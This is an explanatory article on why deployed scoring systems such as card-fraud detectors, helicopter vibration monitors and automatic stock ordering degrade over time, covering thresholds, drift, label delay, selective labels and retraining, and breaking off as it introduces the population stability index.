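# How Long-Running Machine Learning Systems Fail: Fraud Detection, Anomaly Detection, Predictive Maintenance and Stock Ordering

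## What are these systems, and how does a score become an action?

Banks, network operators, aircraft engineers and retailers use software to monitor streams of events too large for people to read. The software gives each event a score, compares the score with a limit and, depending on the result, raises an alarm, suggests an action or takes the action itself. These systems include fraud detection; anomaly detection, which looks for unusual traffic or readings; predictive maintenance, which looks for machine parts about to fail; and automatic stock ordering.

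*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a machine learning model as a function whose parameters come from data. The machine learning system includes the model, the data sources, the code that prepares the inputs, the servers, the application that uses the output and the people who act on it. The learned part is often a small share of the system, and some of the systems described below have no learned part.

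### Four ordinary cases

A customer clicks "purchase" in an online shop. Radar, the fraud detector of the payments company Stripe, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of the payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to Stripe's *How we built it*. It then lets the payment through, blocks it or sends it for further checks. About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Stripe says Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments.

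Card scoring of this kind is more than thirty years old. The San Diego firm HNC introduced its Falcon system in September 1992, according to a press release reposted by Strickland (1993), *Visa, HNC Inc. develop neural network as a weapon to fight fraud*. Falcon used a neural network, a model with many numerical weights, which are adjusted until its outputs fit past examples. First USA Bank was the first American financial institution to install a neural network against card fraud, according to American Banker's *First USA's card-fraud weapon*. The bank ran transactions through the network in batches after the purchase, so it could stop the second misuse of a stolen card but not the first.

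A security program on an office network compares each connection with known attack patterns or with the usual traffic. One night, a computer that normally sends a few megabytes sends several gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. The program raises an alarm, and an analyst finds that a colleague has set up a new backup service. This kind of alarm is called a benign trigger because it fired correctly but the event has a legitimate explanation. Researchers proposed automated intrusion detection in the 1980s, and commercial products followed in the 1990s.

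Helicopters carry vibration sensors on their gearboxes. After a flight, maintenance staff download the recordings to a ground computer, and if the value for a particular gear is too high, they receive a message to investigate. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) recorded that two British operators tested health monitoring over the North Sea between 1987 and 1991. In the early 1990s, operators voluntarily fitted vibration monitoring to almost all the large helicopters serving the North Sea oil and gas industry. The CAA made it compulsory in June 1999 for UK-registered passenger helicopters with more than nine seats, according to its *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring (VHM)* (2018).

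The fourth case is a supermarket's order for milk. Suppose the ordering program forecasts sales of 40 cartons a day, a delivery takes two days, and the store wants 20 cartons in reserve. The program then suggests an order whenever stock falls to 2 × 40 + 20 = 100 cartons. A manager may correct the suggestion, or the order may go straight to the warehouse. The program uses a demand forecast instead of a suspicion score, but otherwise the system works in much the same way. Large retailers began to restock shelves automatically from checkout data in the late 1980s and the 1990s.

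### Fixed rules, data matching, statistical thresholds and learned models

People often call all of this "AI", which hides large differences in how the number comes about.

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down. Mellon Bank's old system flagged any card account with more than four transactions in one day, regardless of the cardholder or the season. It flagged up to 1,000 transactions a day, and investigators made about 150 phone calls a day to find one fraud a week. American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud* reported that, seven months after the bank installed a neural network from the firm Nestor, the system flagged about 400 accounts a day, and investigators made about 120 calls and found four frauds a day. This is a before-and-after comparison from a satisfied customer, and the old rule was easy to improve on. First USA, which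 had relied on human analysis, caught about as many frauds with its network as without it, but its staff had about 30% fewer accounts to review.

Data matching compares records from two sources and flags any disagreement. A benefits agency might compare the income a claimant declared with the income in the tax register. Data matching does not learn from examples as machine learning does, but the consequences for the person flagged can be just as serious.

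A statistical threshold is a limit that engineers calculate from past measurements. In helicopter monitoring, the CAA allows absolute vibration limits, limits based on experience with the whole fleet, and limits learnt for an individual aircraft.

Learned models derive the pattern itself from data. Most fraud models learn from past payments labelled fraudulent or genuine. Gearbox engineers can rarely do the same, because component faults are so uncommon that no large library of them exists. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes an alternative that GE Aviation developed with Bristow Helicopters. Their software fitted a mixture of bell curves to the fleet's historical readings and removed the clusters that looked unlike normal running. It then scored each new set of readings by how poorly the set fitted the remaining clusters. A later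 version converted this score into a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1, so that one threshold could serve every component. The model took its inputs from the existing monitoring system and left that system's own thresholds in place.

Real deployments tend to be mixtures like this one, so anyone investigating a failure has to find out which part produced the number.

### The path from raw data to action, and back

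*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives an unusually complete account of how payment requests are handled, based on the system an industrial partner used every day. The raw data for each request are only the merchant, amount, card, date and time. The payment terminal checks details such as the PIN, the card's status and the available balance. Hand-written blocking rules then refuse requests that look plainly fraudulent, such as an online purchase from an unsecured website. Payments that pass both sets of checks go through.

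The software then computes inputs, called features, from the card's history, such as the average weekly spend, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. These make it possible to detect a payment that looks normal on its own but is unusual for this cardholder.

The system uses the inputs to give an event a score, a number that measures how suspicious or risky the event looks. Some scores come from hand-written rules, which investigators can rewrite. For example, a rule might give a purchase a score of 0.95 if the previous purchase was on another continent less than an hour before. The learned model, which investigators cannot edit, produces its own score by estimating the probability of fraud from all the inputs together.

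The system then raises an alarm or acts if the score is above a threshold. The threshold may be a fixed number, such as 0.9, or depend on how many staff are on duty. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with a limit of 100 alarms a day, which went to the riskiest cases. Under such a limit, the effective threshold changes with the number of payments, so a payment that raises an alarm on a quiet Tuesday may not raise one in the week before Christmas.

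What happens after an alarm varies. Investigators may telephone the cardholder and block the card if the payment was fraudulent. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* notes that some recent systems bypass the investigators when a score is very high and text the cardholder directly. An automated action is a step that takes effect before any person reviews it, such as Radar's refusal of a payment at the checkout. In helicopter monitoring, engineers on the ground look at the data first, because the CAA considers the technology too unreliable even to show vibration warnings to pilots in flight. These engineers call the system's signal an "alert" and use "alarm" only if investigation leads to maintenance work, whereas in fraud and network security "alarm" usually means the signal itself.

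Someone may later learn what the event was, and that finding is called the label. For example, a payment may be labelled "fraud" after the cardholder disowns it. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues distinguish the labels that investigators supply within the day, which cover a tiny fraction of payments, from the rest, which arrive after perhaps a month. The time between a decision and its label is the label delay, and it limits how soon anyone can notice a decline in the system's performance. Many of the late labels are assumptions. If the cardholder doesn't dispute a payment within a set number of days, the system records it as genuine, so a fraud that the victim overlooked enters the training data with the wrong label.

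Other outcomes are never observed. A bank that blocks a payment cannot find out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Labels are called selective labels when they exist for only some events because the system's own decisions determined which outcomes could be observed. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* explains that the company partly addresses this problem by altering the reported score for a small subset of payments, so that it can measure the model's performance and collect data for later models.

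The labels are then used for retraining. In the card system this happens once a day, usually in the evening, when enough of the investigators' findings have come in. Changes take longer in aviation, where a new vibration threshold needs the agreement of the organisation that designed the system and comes with approved maintenance documents. Retraining also completes a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data that its owners later use to judge or retrain it. In the card system, the model chooses which payments investigators check, and their findings shape the next model.

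### Approve, review or block

Fraud departments seldom use a single threshold. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, sets out the usual arrangement with a low threshold λ_L and a high threshold λ_H. For an event with score S:

- approve if S ≤ λ_L
- send to a person if λ_L < S < λ_H
- block if S ≥ λ_H

Each automated action has its own error rate. The approve error is the share of fraud among approved events, P(fraud | S ≤ λ_L). The block error is the share of honest customers among those blocked, P(honest | S ≥ λ_H). An organisation can set a separate limit for each, since missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer do different amounts of harm.

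Stripe's fraud software, for example, scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, it blocks those at 75 or above and labels those from 65 to 74 as elevated risk. Elevated-risk payments go through unless the merchant's rules stop them. Only some price plans let merchants send these payments to a person for review, so many merchants in effect approve them. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes a control that changes the threshold to block more payments while a merchant is under attack, then restores the normal setting. Stripe is also replacing the default rule that blocks on this single score with separate models whose limits depend on whether the merchant prioritises protection or revenue.

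Suppose a system handles 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent, the same 0.2% rate that Carcillo and colleagues report for their data. The system approves 99,000 payments, including 40 frauds. It sends 900 to investigators, including 70 frauds, and blocks 100, including 90 frauds. The approve error is 40 in 99,000, or 0.04%, and the block error is 10 in 100, or 10%. If "flagged" means either reviewed or blocked, the other measures have the following values.

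| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the harmful event is among all events | 200 of 100,000 payments, or 0.2% |
| False positive | A harmless event that the system flags | One of the 840 honest payments reviewed or blocked |
| False negative | A harmful event that the system misses | One of the 40 approved frauds |
| False positive rate | The share of harmless events that the system flags | 840 of 99,800, or 0.84% |
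| Precision | The share of flagged events that are truly harmful | 160 of 1,000, or 16% |
| Recall | The share of harmful events that the system flags | 160 of 200, or 80% |

The system flags fewer than one honest payment in a hundred, yet most of its alarms are false because honest payments are far more common than fraudulent ones. Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. As Stripe tells card issuers, blocking more transactions lets less fraud through but raises the false positive rate.

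### Drift, and what counts as failure

All these figures describe a single moment, but the data a system receives, or what those data mean, can change over time. Any such change is called drift, including a new payment method becoming popular. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link between an input and its label does not. For example, a bank that signs up thousands of students may see many more small online purchases, each as likely to be legitimate as before. In concept drift, the link itself changes. If thieves learn to make small supermarket purchases like those of ordinary customers, such purchases are no longer a sign of safety.

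Wrong answers are the most obvious way these systems fail, but not the only one. In 2002 engineers removed a Super Puma helicopter's gearbox and found a large crack in one of its gears. According to the CAA, the vibration monitoring had given no alert. A separate detector had picked up a metal chip, which a secondary crack had released by chance.

A decline that nobody notices is also a failure. Naveed and colleagues point out that a system can stay available and return technically valid responses while its predictions get worse, so the usual checks on speed and uptime don't detect the decline. Another kind of failure is a harmful action, such as a block that leaves an honest traveller without money or an automatic order that fills a storeroom with food that will spoil. This can happen even when the system's scores are about as accurate as its makers promised, if the threshold is badly placed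 or nobody can reverse the action in time.

The service can also fail. Stripe's documentation describes the rare case in which an error prevents Radar from evaluating a payment. The risk level is then "unknown", and in Stripe's example the payment goes through.

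## Why does a system that was accurate at launch get worse?

A fraud model stays as accurate as it was at launch only while new payments resemble the ones it learned from. Payments can change in more than one way, and probability notation helps to tell these changes apart.

Let x stand for everything the system knows about an event, such as the amount, the shop and the time. Let y be the label, with y = 1 for a fraud and y = 0 for an honest payment. The joint distribution P(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and label occurs, and it splits into two factors:

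P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) describes the mix of events, including how many payments are online, happen at night or exceed €500. P(y | x) is the chance that a payment with those inputs is fraudulent or honest, which is what a fraud model tries to estimate. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) alone, and concept drift is a change in P(y | x). Cox's *Big data takes aim at COVID-19 chargeback fraud* gives an example from 2020. A large purchase from a new online account used to look suspicious, but it became normal once many people were shopping online for the first time. The chance of fraud for the same inputs had fallen, which is concept drift.

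Covariate shift sounds harmless, because what the model learned is still true. The trouble is that a model's errors are spread unevenly. Suppose a system flags 0.5% of honest in-store payments and 3% of honest online ones. If 20% of honest payments are online, the overall false positive rate is

0.80 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 3% = 1%

If the online share rises to 60%, it becomes

0.40 × 0.5% + 0.60 × 3% = 2%

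The system now raises 2,000 false alarms for every 100,000 honest payments, up from 1,000. Nobody has changed the model, and it flags honest payments from each group of customers at the same rate as before.

The base rate of fraud can change too. *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (Mao, Liu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2018) describes how this happens at online shops. Criminals constantly test the defences, and when they find a loophole they place many more orders. To show the effect, the paper splits the joint distribution the other way round, as P(y) × P(x | y), where P(y = 1) is the base rate and P(x | y = 1) describes what frauds look like.

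Suppose a certain kind of purchase is 20 times as common among frauds as among honest payments. At a base rate of 0.2%, Bayes' rule gives such a purchase about a 4% chance of being fraudulent. At a base rate of 1%, the chance is about 17%. So a change in the base rate also changes P(y | x), even if frauds and honest payments each look the same as before. After a rise like this one, the old model's probabilities are too low, but it still ranks payments correctly from least to most suspicious, so a new threshold may be enough to fix the problem.

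### Sudden, gradual and seasonal change

The timing of a change affects how well an operator can respond. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulates three patterns of drift. In abrupt drift, the link between inputs and labels switches at a single moment, as when a fraud pattern changes overnight. In gradual drift, the old link blends into the new one, as when tastes shift over several weeks. In recurring drift, the data alternate between two states, as with weekdays and weekends.

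Real card data contain a good deal of recurring change. In *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection*, Lucas, Portier and colleagues (2019) studied in-store payments from Belgian credit cards over the 92 days from March to May 2015. For every pair of days, they trained a classifier on 20,000 payments from each day to predict which day a payment came from, then tested it on another 5,000 from each. The further the classifier's accuracy rose above chance, the more the payments on the two days differed.

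The days fell into four groups that matched the calendar almost exactly: ordinary working days; Saturdays and most Fridays; Sundays and public holidays; and weekdays in the school holidays. The method ignores the fraud labels, so it measures only changes in P(x). The researchers then gave a fraud model the type of day as an extra input. Its average score rose from 0.199 to 0.204, on a measure that summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and has a maximum of 1, but the score fell in two of the five test weeks. So although a classifier could easily detect the differences between days, they mattered little for catching fraud, at least with the simple inputs used here.

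Dasari found a stronger example of this in IEEE-CIS, a public fraud dataset of 590,000 payments. A strict statistical test showed that 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted between the earlier and later halves of the data, yet the model showed no consistent loss of accuracy. Inputs drift all the time, often with no harmful effect.

### How fast does an untouched model decay?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is the source of the widely repeated figure that 91% of machine learning models get worse with time, though its experiment was narrower than that suggests. The researchers applied four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs of model and dataset. The datasets covered temperature and humidity in Basel, patients' waits at four hospital facilities, departure delays at 15 American airports and the closing prices of 11 shares.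 The models were a penalised linear regression, a neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and gradient boosting.

To imitate ageing, they picked a random launch date, trained a model on the year before it, froze the model and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They ran 20,000 such trials and each time calculated

relative error = MSE at the later date ÷ MSE at launch

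where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Some models stayed accurate for years, some worsened slowly, and others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one weather dataset, a neural network did well for about a year before its error rose sharply, while linear regression stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the typical error barely grew but the spread of errors widened, so bad predictions became more common even though the average still looked reassuring. Some errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, even where the original data showed no visible seasonal pattern.

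The 91% is the share of the 128 pairs in which the researchers saw degradation, not the share of working systems that fail or the size of the loss. Every task was to predict a quantity such as a temperature or a delay, so the experiment included no fraud, intrusion or fault detection. The researchers also left out datasets in which the quantity to be predicted changed abruptly, which if anything should have made the degradation milder.

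Vela and colleagues also argue that ageing is separate from drift, which can trigger it but not fully explain it. This seems too strong. The expected error of a frozen model depends only on the model and on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(x, y). If the error keeps rising, P(x, y) has changed, even if a chart of the outcome shows no obvious shift. Their results do support the more practical point that visible drift is a poor predictor of which model will fail and when.

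Few production systems stay frozen in this way. The card fraud system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described, for example, retrains every day. A frozen test shows how quickly a model becomes outdated, and so how much upkeep it needs, but it doesn't measure the error rate of a system that receives that upkeep.

Later work also finds that models get worse with age. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compares a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month, and the gap between them widened over time. The size of the effect varies widely, though. For *Drift Happens* (2026), Holzinger and Colletti trained models on data up to a given date and tested them on later periods. One task was to tell male from female pupils in American school portraits taken between 1905 and 2013. The most accurate type of network scored about 93% on portraits from its training period but only 79%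 on later ones. A much simpler network lost half as much, though it started from only 69%. When the task was to sort scientific papers by subject, most models lost about three points over the years. The researchers think the most useful clues, such as details of hair and dress, are often the first to go out of date. They add that the networks also differed in size, which may account for part of the result.

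Fraud data show a similar spread. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) reports a test in which models were trained on the earliest 75% of the IEEE-CIS payments and tested on the latest 25%. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest payment, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC of a boosted-tree model fell by 0.0017 to 0.900, while that of a neural network that processed payments as sequences fell by 0.0626 to 0.858. Both models faced the same drift, so the difference came from the models.

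Decay can also be hard to see in a single model's record. In Elastic's *Beware Steep Decline*, a security team trained nine versions of a malware detector on files seen up to successive months of 2017, then tested each version on every later month. On files from December, the versions with older training data generally did worse. Yet no single version declined steadily, perhaps because some months' files were easier to classify. The team could see the decay only by comparing older and newer versions on the same files.

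### The shock of 2020

In the spring of 2020, the Covid lockdowns changed buying habits within weeks. In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) trained a boosted-tree model on a French bank's online card payments from 2018 in two countries. They then tested it on other 2018 payments and on the dataset's 2020 payments. AUC fell from 90.0% on the 2018 payments to 66.5% on the 2020 payments in one country, and from 93.5% to 75.5% in the other.

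The pandemic probably does not account for all of that decline. The model went two years without retraining, so some of the decline is ordinary ageing. The 2018 and 2020 data also came from two separately built datasets, and the researchers used the software's default settings instead of a bank's tuned system. They also tested anomaly detectors, which learn only what honest payments look like, hoping that these would still catch a new kind of fraud. Some of them hardly declined, but their scores were low to begin with. One of the steadiest scored about 62% in the first country in both years, which was below the boosted-tree model's score even after its decline.

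American Express had a replacement fraud model almost ready when the Covid lockdowns began. According to Tech Brew's *Amex’s Fraud Detection AI Was Ready to Go Live. Then Covid Hit* (2021), customers set off new fraud alerts as they stockpiled, visited unfamiliar supermarkets and moved their shopping online. Staff manually overrode the existing model for types of purchase it would probably have treated as suspicious, while the modelling team reworked the new one. Cloud computing capacity was so short that testing a single idea could take a month. The rollout should have taken about three months but took nearly a year, and the new model reached all 112 million cards in January 2021.

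The pandemic did not make every system worse. In the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), about 35% of 26 banks surveyed in August 2020 reported a negative effect on their models' performance, but the survey did not measure its size. An executive at Mastercard told Kahn (2020), in *Cybercriminals adapt to coronavirus faster than the A.I. cops hunting them*, that systems which check several forms of identity together could easily handle the change, because people were still buying similar things from similar brands. This is a supplier's opinion of its own product, but the reasoning is sound, because inputs that the lockdown did not affect kept their meaning. A hospital model that predicted infections even did slightly better during the pandemic. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2021) suggests that extra precautions may have reduced the number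 of infections caught in hospital, which are harder to predict.

The delivery company Instacart used a model to predict whether an item would be on the shelf when a shopper came for it. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that starting in mid-March, the metric Instacart used to evaluate these predictions fell from 93% to 61%, then recovered to about 85% by June. The metric is not fully explained, and part of the fall may reflect empty shelves more than bad predictions, since VentureBeat's *How Instacart remade its systems* reports a drop of nearly 30% in ordered items being found. But Instacart has written that the gap between predicted and actual availability grew, so the model did get worse.

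### Criminals who adapt

A lockdown changes how people shop whether or not a fraud model is in use, but criminals change their behaviour because of the model and look for whatever it misses. Mao and colleagues tracked ten products in an online market and found that criminals were attacking one on 1 March and had moved to another by 15 April. The researchers wrote that when a merchant closes one gap, fraudsters may easily find another or turn their attention elsewhere.

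Thieves can also copy honest customers, which is harder to counter. In 2020 Pedro Bizarro of the fraud-detection company Feedzai told Kahn about "sugar and rice" fraud, in which thieves use stolen card numbers to buy groceries instead of airline tickets or luxury goods. In the notation above, this brings P(x | y = 1) closer to P(x | y = 0). The purchase in the earlier example was 20 times as common among frauds as among honest payments and had a 4% chance of being fraud. If thieves move to purchases that are only twice as common among frauds, the chance at the same base rate drops to 0.4%. If they copied honest customers perfectly, the chance would equal the base rate, and retraining on the same inputs could not separate fraud from honest payments. The bank would need a new input that the thieves had not yet learned to imitate, such as the device used.

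Network security has more recent measurements of the same contest. Some malware generates long lists of web domain names that infected computers can use to reach the attacker, and defenders train models to recognise these names. *DRIFT* (2026) trained three detectors on data from one year and tested them on later years, up to 2025. The share of malicious names that the detectors missed rose sharply as the gap between the training and test years grew. Models trained on 2023 data started with fairly low error rates and deteriorated within a year or two. The test cannot show that attackers were reacting to these particular detectors, but changes in how malware generates names affect the defender in the same way whatever the reason for them.

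AI has made some of this imitation easier. Martin Rehak of the security firm Resistant AI said that by 2020 sophisticated criminals were using machine learning to produce fake documents, identity photos and even fingerprints that could fool automated checks on new customers. Bizarro added that criminal groups were selling packaged software along with stolen card numbers, so attackers needed less skill. Both men sell defences against such attacks, and Kahn gives no figures for how often the fakes worked. Still, if each attempt takes less effort, criminals can try more variations, and a pattern that a detector has learned may go out of date sooner.

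### Retraining and its limits

Frequent retraining helps, but it does not always stop the decline in performance. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a fraud detector over four successive periods. Without updates, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The best retrained version scored 0.22 in the last period.

Sometimes a system can be repaired without retraining. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes an industrial anomaly detector that was trained on data from 2015 and raised three or four false alarms an hour on data from 2017. Resetting its threshold using normal readings from 2017 brought the false alarms back under control. But the growing prediction errors suggested that the relationships between the readings had changed, and the researchers judged retraining to be more reliable.

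Another approach is to keep the model and refresh its inputs. Mao and colleagues calculated fraud rates for each product, email domain and billing country over the past four and eight weeks, updated them daily and fed them to the model. With the false positive rate held at 0.5%, recall rose by about 2% for one business partner and 12% for another, relative to the same model without these inputs. The training and test payments came from the same period, so these gains do not directly measure whether the inputs slow the model's decline, but in a separate comparison on later data, the model with these inputs declined less. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a related method, part of a live fraud-prevention system, that gives older data less and less weight. In a simulated shock, where a reliable signal and a useless one swapped places, the version that reduced the weight of old data faster also recovered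 faster.

How often to retrain depends partly on money. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) balances the cost of retraining against the cost of the mistakes an old model makes. Dasari simulated systems that could be retrained only a limited number of times. When drift was abrupt or gradual, a fixed schedule beat two methods that waited for signs of trouble before retraining. Those two methods did better only when drift was recurring. When a simple linear model updated after every event, full retraining made no practical difference. But in these simulations the true label arrived immediately after each prediction, whereas most labels for card payments take about a month. The old model also stays in service while its replacement is trained and installed.

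Retraining can also make a model forget older patterns that still matter. During the pandemic, Instacart trained on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. This suited a month when habits changed daily, but ten days of data leave out most seasonal events, such as Christmas and school holidays. In one of the weather experiments by Vela and colleagues, a neural network trained on three months of data had higher error peaks than the same network trained on a full year. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), a clinical model trained only on the latest year's records lost 11.5% of its performance within two years when tested at another institution, compared with 2.6% for a method designed to withstand drift.

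Forgetting is more dangerous when someone can exploit it. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (2025) points out that if a laundering method is absent from the newest data, a model retrained on those data forgets the method, and launderers can return to it. Keeping older examples in the training set guards against this, but too many leave the model fitted to outdated customer behavior.

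A retrained model may also treat familiar cases differently. Elastic warns that retraining can change the verdict on a file even when the file has not changed. When Vela and colleagues refitted a model of hospital waits on successive three-month periods, the average age of the waiting patients raised the prediction in some periods and lowered it in others.

The most serious problem is that the new data may be wrong. Frauds that cardholders overlook enter the training data as genuine payments, so retraining helps thieves who keep their purchases small enough to escape notice. Genuine payments can also be labelled as fraud. The system's own rejections provide labels almost at once, but Mao and colleagues call them a doubtful source because no person has checked them. If a bank treats every rejection as a confirmed fraud, each honest customer the old model blocked makes the new model more likely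 to block similar customers. Stock-ordering programs have a similar problem, because a sale lost to an empty shelf leaves no record.

Retraining more often only passes such errors on sooner. Automatic retraining is safe only with a trustworthy, up-to-date supply of true outcomes, and Vela and colleagues note that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid it.

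## Why can operators not see at once that a system has got worse?

Checking whether a system still works requires the same labels as retraining it, and in fraud detection most of those labels arrive late or never.

### One stolen-card payment

Suppose that on 1 March a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a €180 jacket online.

| Date | What happens | Label in the bank's records |
|---|---|---|
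| 1 March, at the checkout | The score is below the threshold, so the payment goes through | None |
| 1 March, evening | Investigators finish checking the day's riskiest payments, which did not include this one | None |
| 28 March | The cardholder reads the monthly statement and complains | Disputed |
| April | The bank asks the shop for its side of the story | Disputed |
| 20 May | The bank upholds the complaint | Fraud |

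The label delay here is 80 days. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) states, without measuring it, that the usual delay in fraud detection is 30 to 180 days, counted to the end of the dispute or investigation. The card system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described waits only about a month for complaints. If the cardholder had read the statement in mid-April, that system would already have recorded the jacket as an honest purchase.

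Operators in other fields wait longer for outcomes. Solozobov gives 12 to 36 months for consumer loans, which must first be repaid or default, and notes that reports of suspected money laundering may take years to resolve.

The delay can be expensive. Suppose the 100,000 payments in the earlier example, where the system flags 160 of 200 frauds, are one day's traffic. If a new kind of fraud cuts recall from 80% to 60% on 1 March, the system misses 40 more frauds a day. With a delay of 80 days, it misses about 3,200 extra frauds before the bank has final labels for even the first day.

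Some cardholders complain within days, so the bank has some information in the meantime. It can compare weeks by counting the complaints made within ten days of each payment. If a typical week's payments draw 20 such complaints per 100,000, and those from the first week of March draw 35, something has probably changed. This comparison only works if customers complain as promptly as they used to.

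Investigators report their findings the same day, but these measure only how precise the alarms are. In an example from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, investigators check 100 cards and find 40 of the 50 that are fraudulent that day. Precision is 40% and recall is 80%. The bank knows about the 40 that evening, but it learns that there were 50 only after the label delay. If the number of fraudulent cards rose to 200 and investigators still found 40 among the 100 they checked, precision would still be 40% and the daily figures would look the same, but recall would have fallen to 20%.

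### Blocked payments have no label

When a system blocks a payment, no money moves and the cardholder has nothing to dispute. A thief tries another card or shop, and an honest customer may do the same or give up. A few honest customers call the bank, but the bank doesn't know how many others were blocked and didn't call.

These are the selective labels described earlier. Victims complain, so the bank can eventually estimate how much fraud it approved, but it has no similar way to estimate how many honest customers it blocked. In the earlier example, 10 of the 100 blocked payments were honest, but a real bank could not find that number in its own records.

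The problem also occurs outside fraud detection. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven focus groups with 37 practitioners. In three of the groups, the system's own actions hid the outcomes that the team needed to check the model. For example, if a hospital gives early help to patients whom a model flags as likely to be readmitted, some of them are never readmitted. The records then can't show whether the model was wrong or the help worked.

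### Training on the model's own choices

Blocking also leaves a gap in the next model's training data. Suppose customers make 1,000 late-night phone purchases, of which 300 are fraudulent. The model blocks 280, including 270 frauds. The 720 that go through include only 30 frauds, or about 4%. A new model trained on completed payments alone would learn that late-night phone purchases carry a 4% risk, when the true figure is 30%. It might then approve purchases that the old model would have blocked, and losses would rise after an update meant to reduce them. Counting every blocked payment as fraud would avoid this, but it would mislabel the 10 legitimate purchases that were blocked and train the new model to repeat the old one's mistakes.

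The investigators' findings are biased in another way, because the model picked the cards they checked. Fraud is far more common among these cards than among payments overall, where the rate is 0.2%. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues warn that a model trained only on these findings learns to sort the most suspicious payments and may do badly on ordinary ones, which make up almost all the traffic. The late labels are more representative because they also cover ordinary payments, but they may reflect last month's fraud.

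The researchers' solution was to keep the two sets apart. They trained one model on the investigators' findings and another on the late labels, then averaged the two probabilities:

P(fraud | x) = 0.5 × P_findings(fraud | x) + 0.5 × P_late(fraud | x)

They tested this on more than 75 million online payments by European cardholders, collected over three years, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. Each model was a random forest of 100 decision trees. For comparison, they trained systems on the same labels mixed together. Separate training worked better because the late labels heavily outnumber the recent findings in a mixed training set. The idea came from Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*.

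The team also tried a textbook correction for biased samples, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble ordinary traffic, but it did not help with the investigators' findings. One limit of the experiment is that the team assumed every late label arrives after the same number of days. Another is that the models scored only payments that had already passed the blocking rules, so the results apply to biased checking and not to learning from blocked payments.

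Another way to reduce the bias is for investigators to check some payments that do not look risky. Carcillo and colleagues tested methods that spend most of the day's 100 checks on the riskiest payments and the rest on payments chosen because checking them might improve the model. Earlier research that they cite found random choice better at detecting changes in parts of the data that are rarely checked. But at a base rate of 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find only about one fraud every five days, and the researchers say no real fraud department could realistically choose all its checks that way. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expect investigators to ignore requests to check payments that are probably genuine.

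An easier method is to label a random sample of unchecked payments as genuine without investigating them. At the same base rate, only about one label in 500 would be wrong, but the wrong labels would be on frauds that the model had missed.

### Letting a few blocked payments through

To learn about blocked payments, a bank has to let some of them go ahead. Suppose a system decides to block 10,000 payments. The bank picks 100 of these at random, lets them through and waits for the labels. If 40 prove fraudulent, the estimated precision of the blocks is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of

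0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) = 0.40 ± 0.096

or roughly 30% to 50%. So somewhere between 5,000 and 7,000 of the 10,000 decisions to block were aimed at honest customers. Without the released payments, the bank would have had no sound basis for any figure.

Releasing these 100 payments lets through 40 frauds that the system had correctly identified. If the average loss is €150, they cost the bank €6,000, though 60 honest purchases also go ahead. For a more exact answer, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many releases, so the bank would have to release 400 payments, with about 160 frauds and €24,000 in losses.

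The bank has to choose at random which payments to release from among those it would otherwise block. If it releases only small payments, or only those that scored just above the threshold, it learns only about payments of that kind. A bank that releases one in 100 can also train the system on these payments by counting each as 100. But their labels take as long to arrive as any others, and a fraud that the cardholder overlooks is still labelled honest, which makes the system's blocks look less accurate than they are.

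Stripe alters the scores of a small subset of payments for a similar purpose. Among the seven focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, a financial technology team and an e-commerce team deliberately did not act on a small share of cases. A bank and an industrial technology company wanted the same information, but regulation and business risk stopped them.

### Watching the inputs instead

Many teams therefore monitor the inputs, which they can measure immediately. They usually compare recent data with a reference sample, such as the training data, and raise an alarm if the two differ too much.

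In finance the most common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. An engineer divides the range of an input into bins and works out the share of events in each bin, both in the reference sample (rᵢ) and in the recent data (cᵢ). Then

PSI = Σ (cᵢ − rᵢ) × ln(cᵢ / rᵢ)

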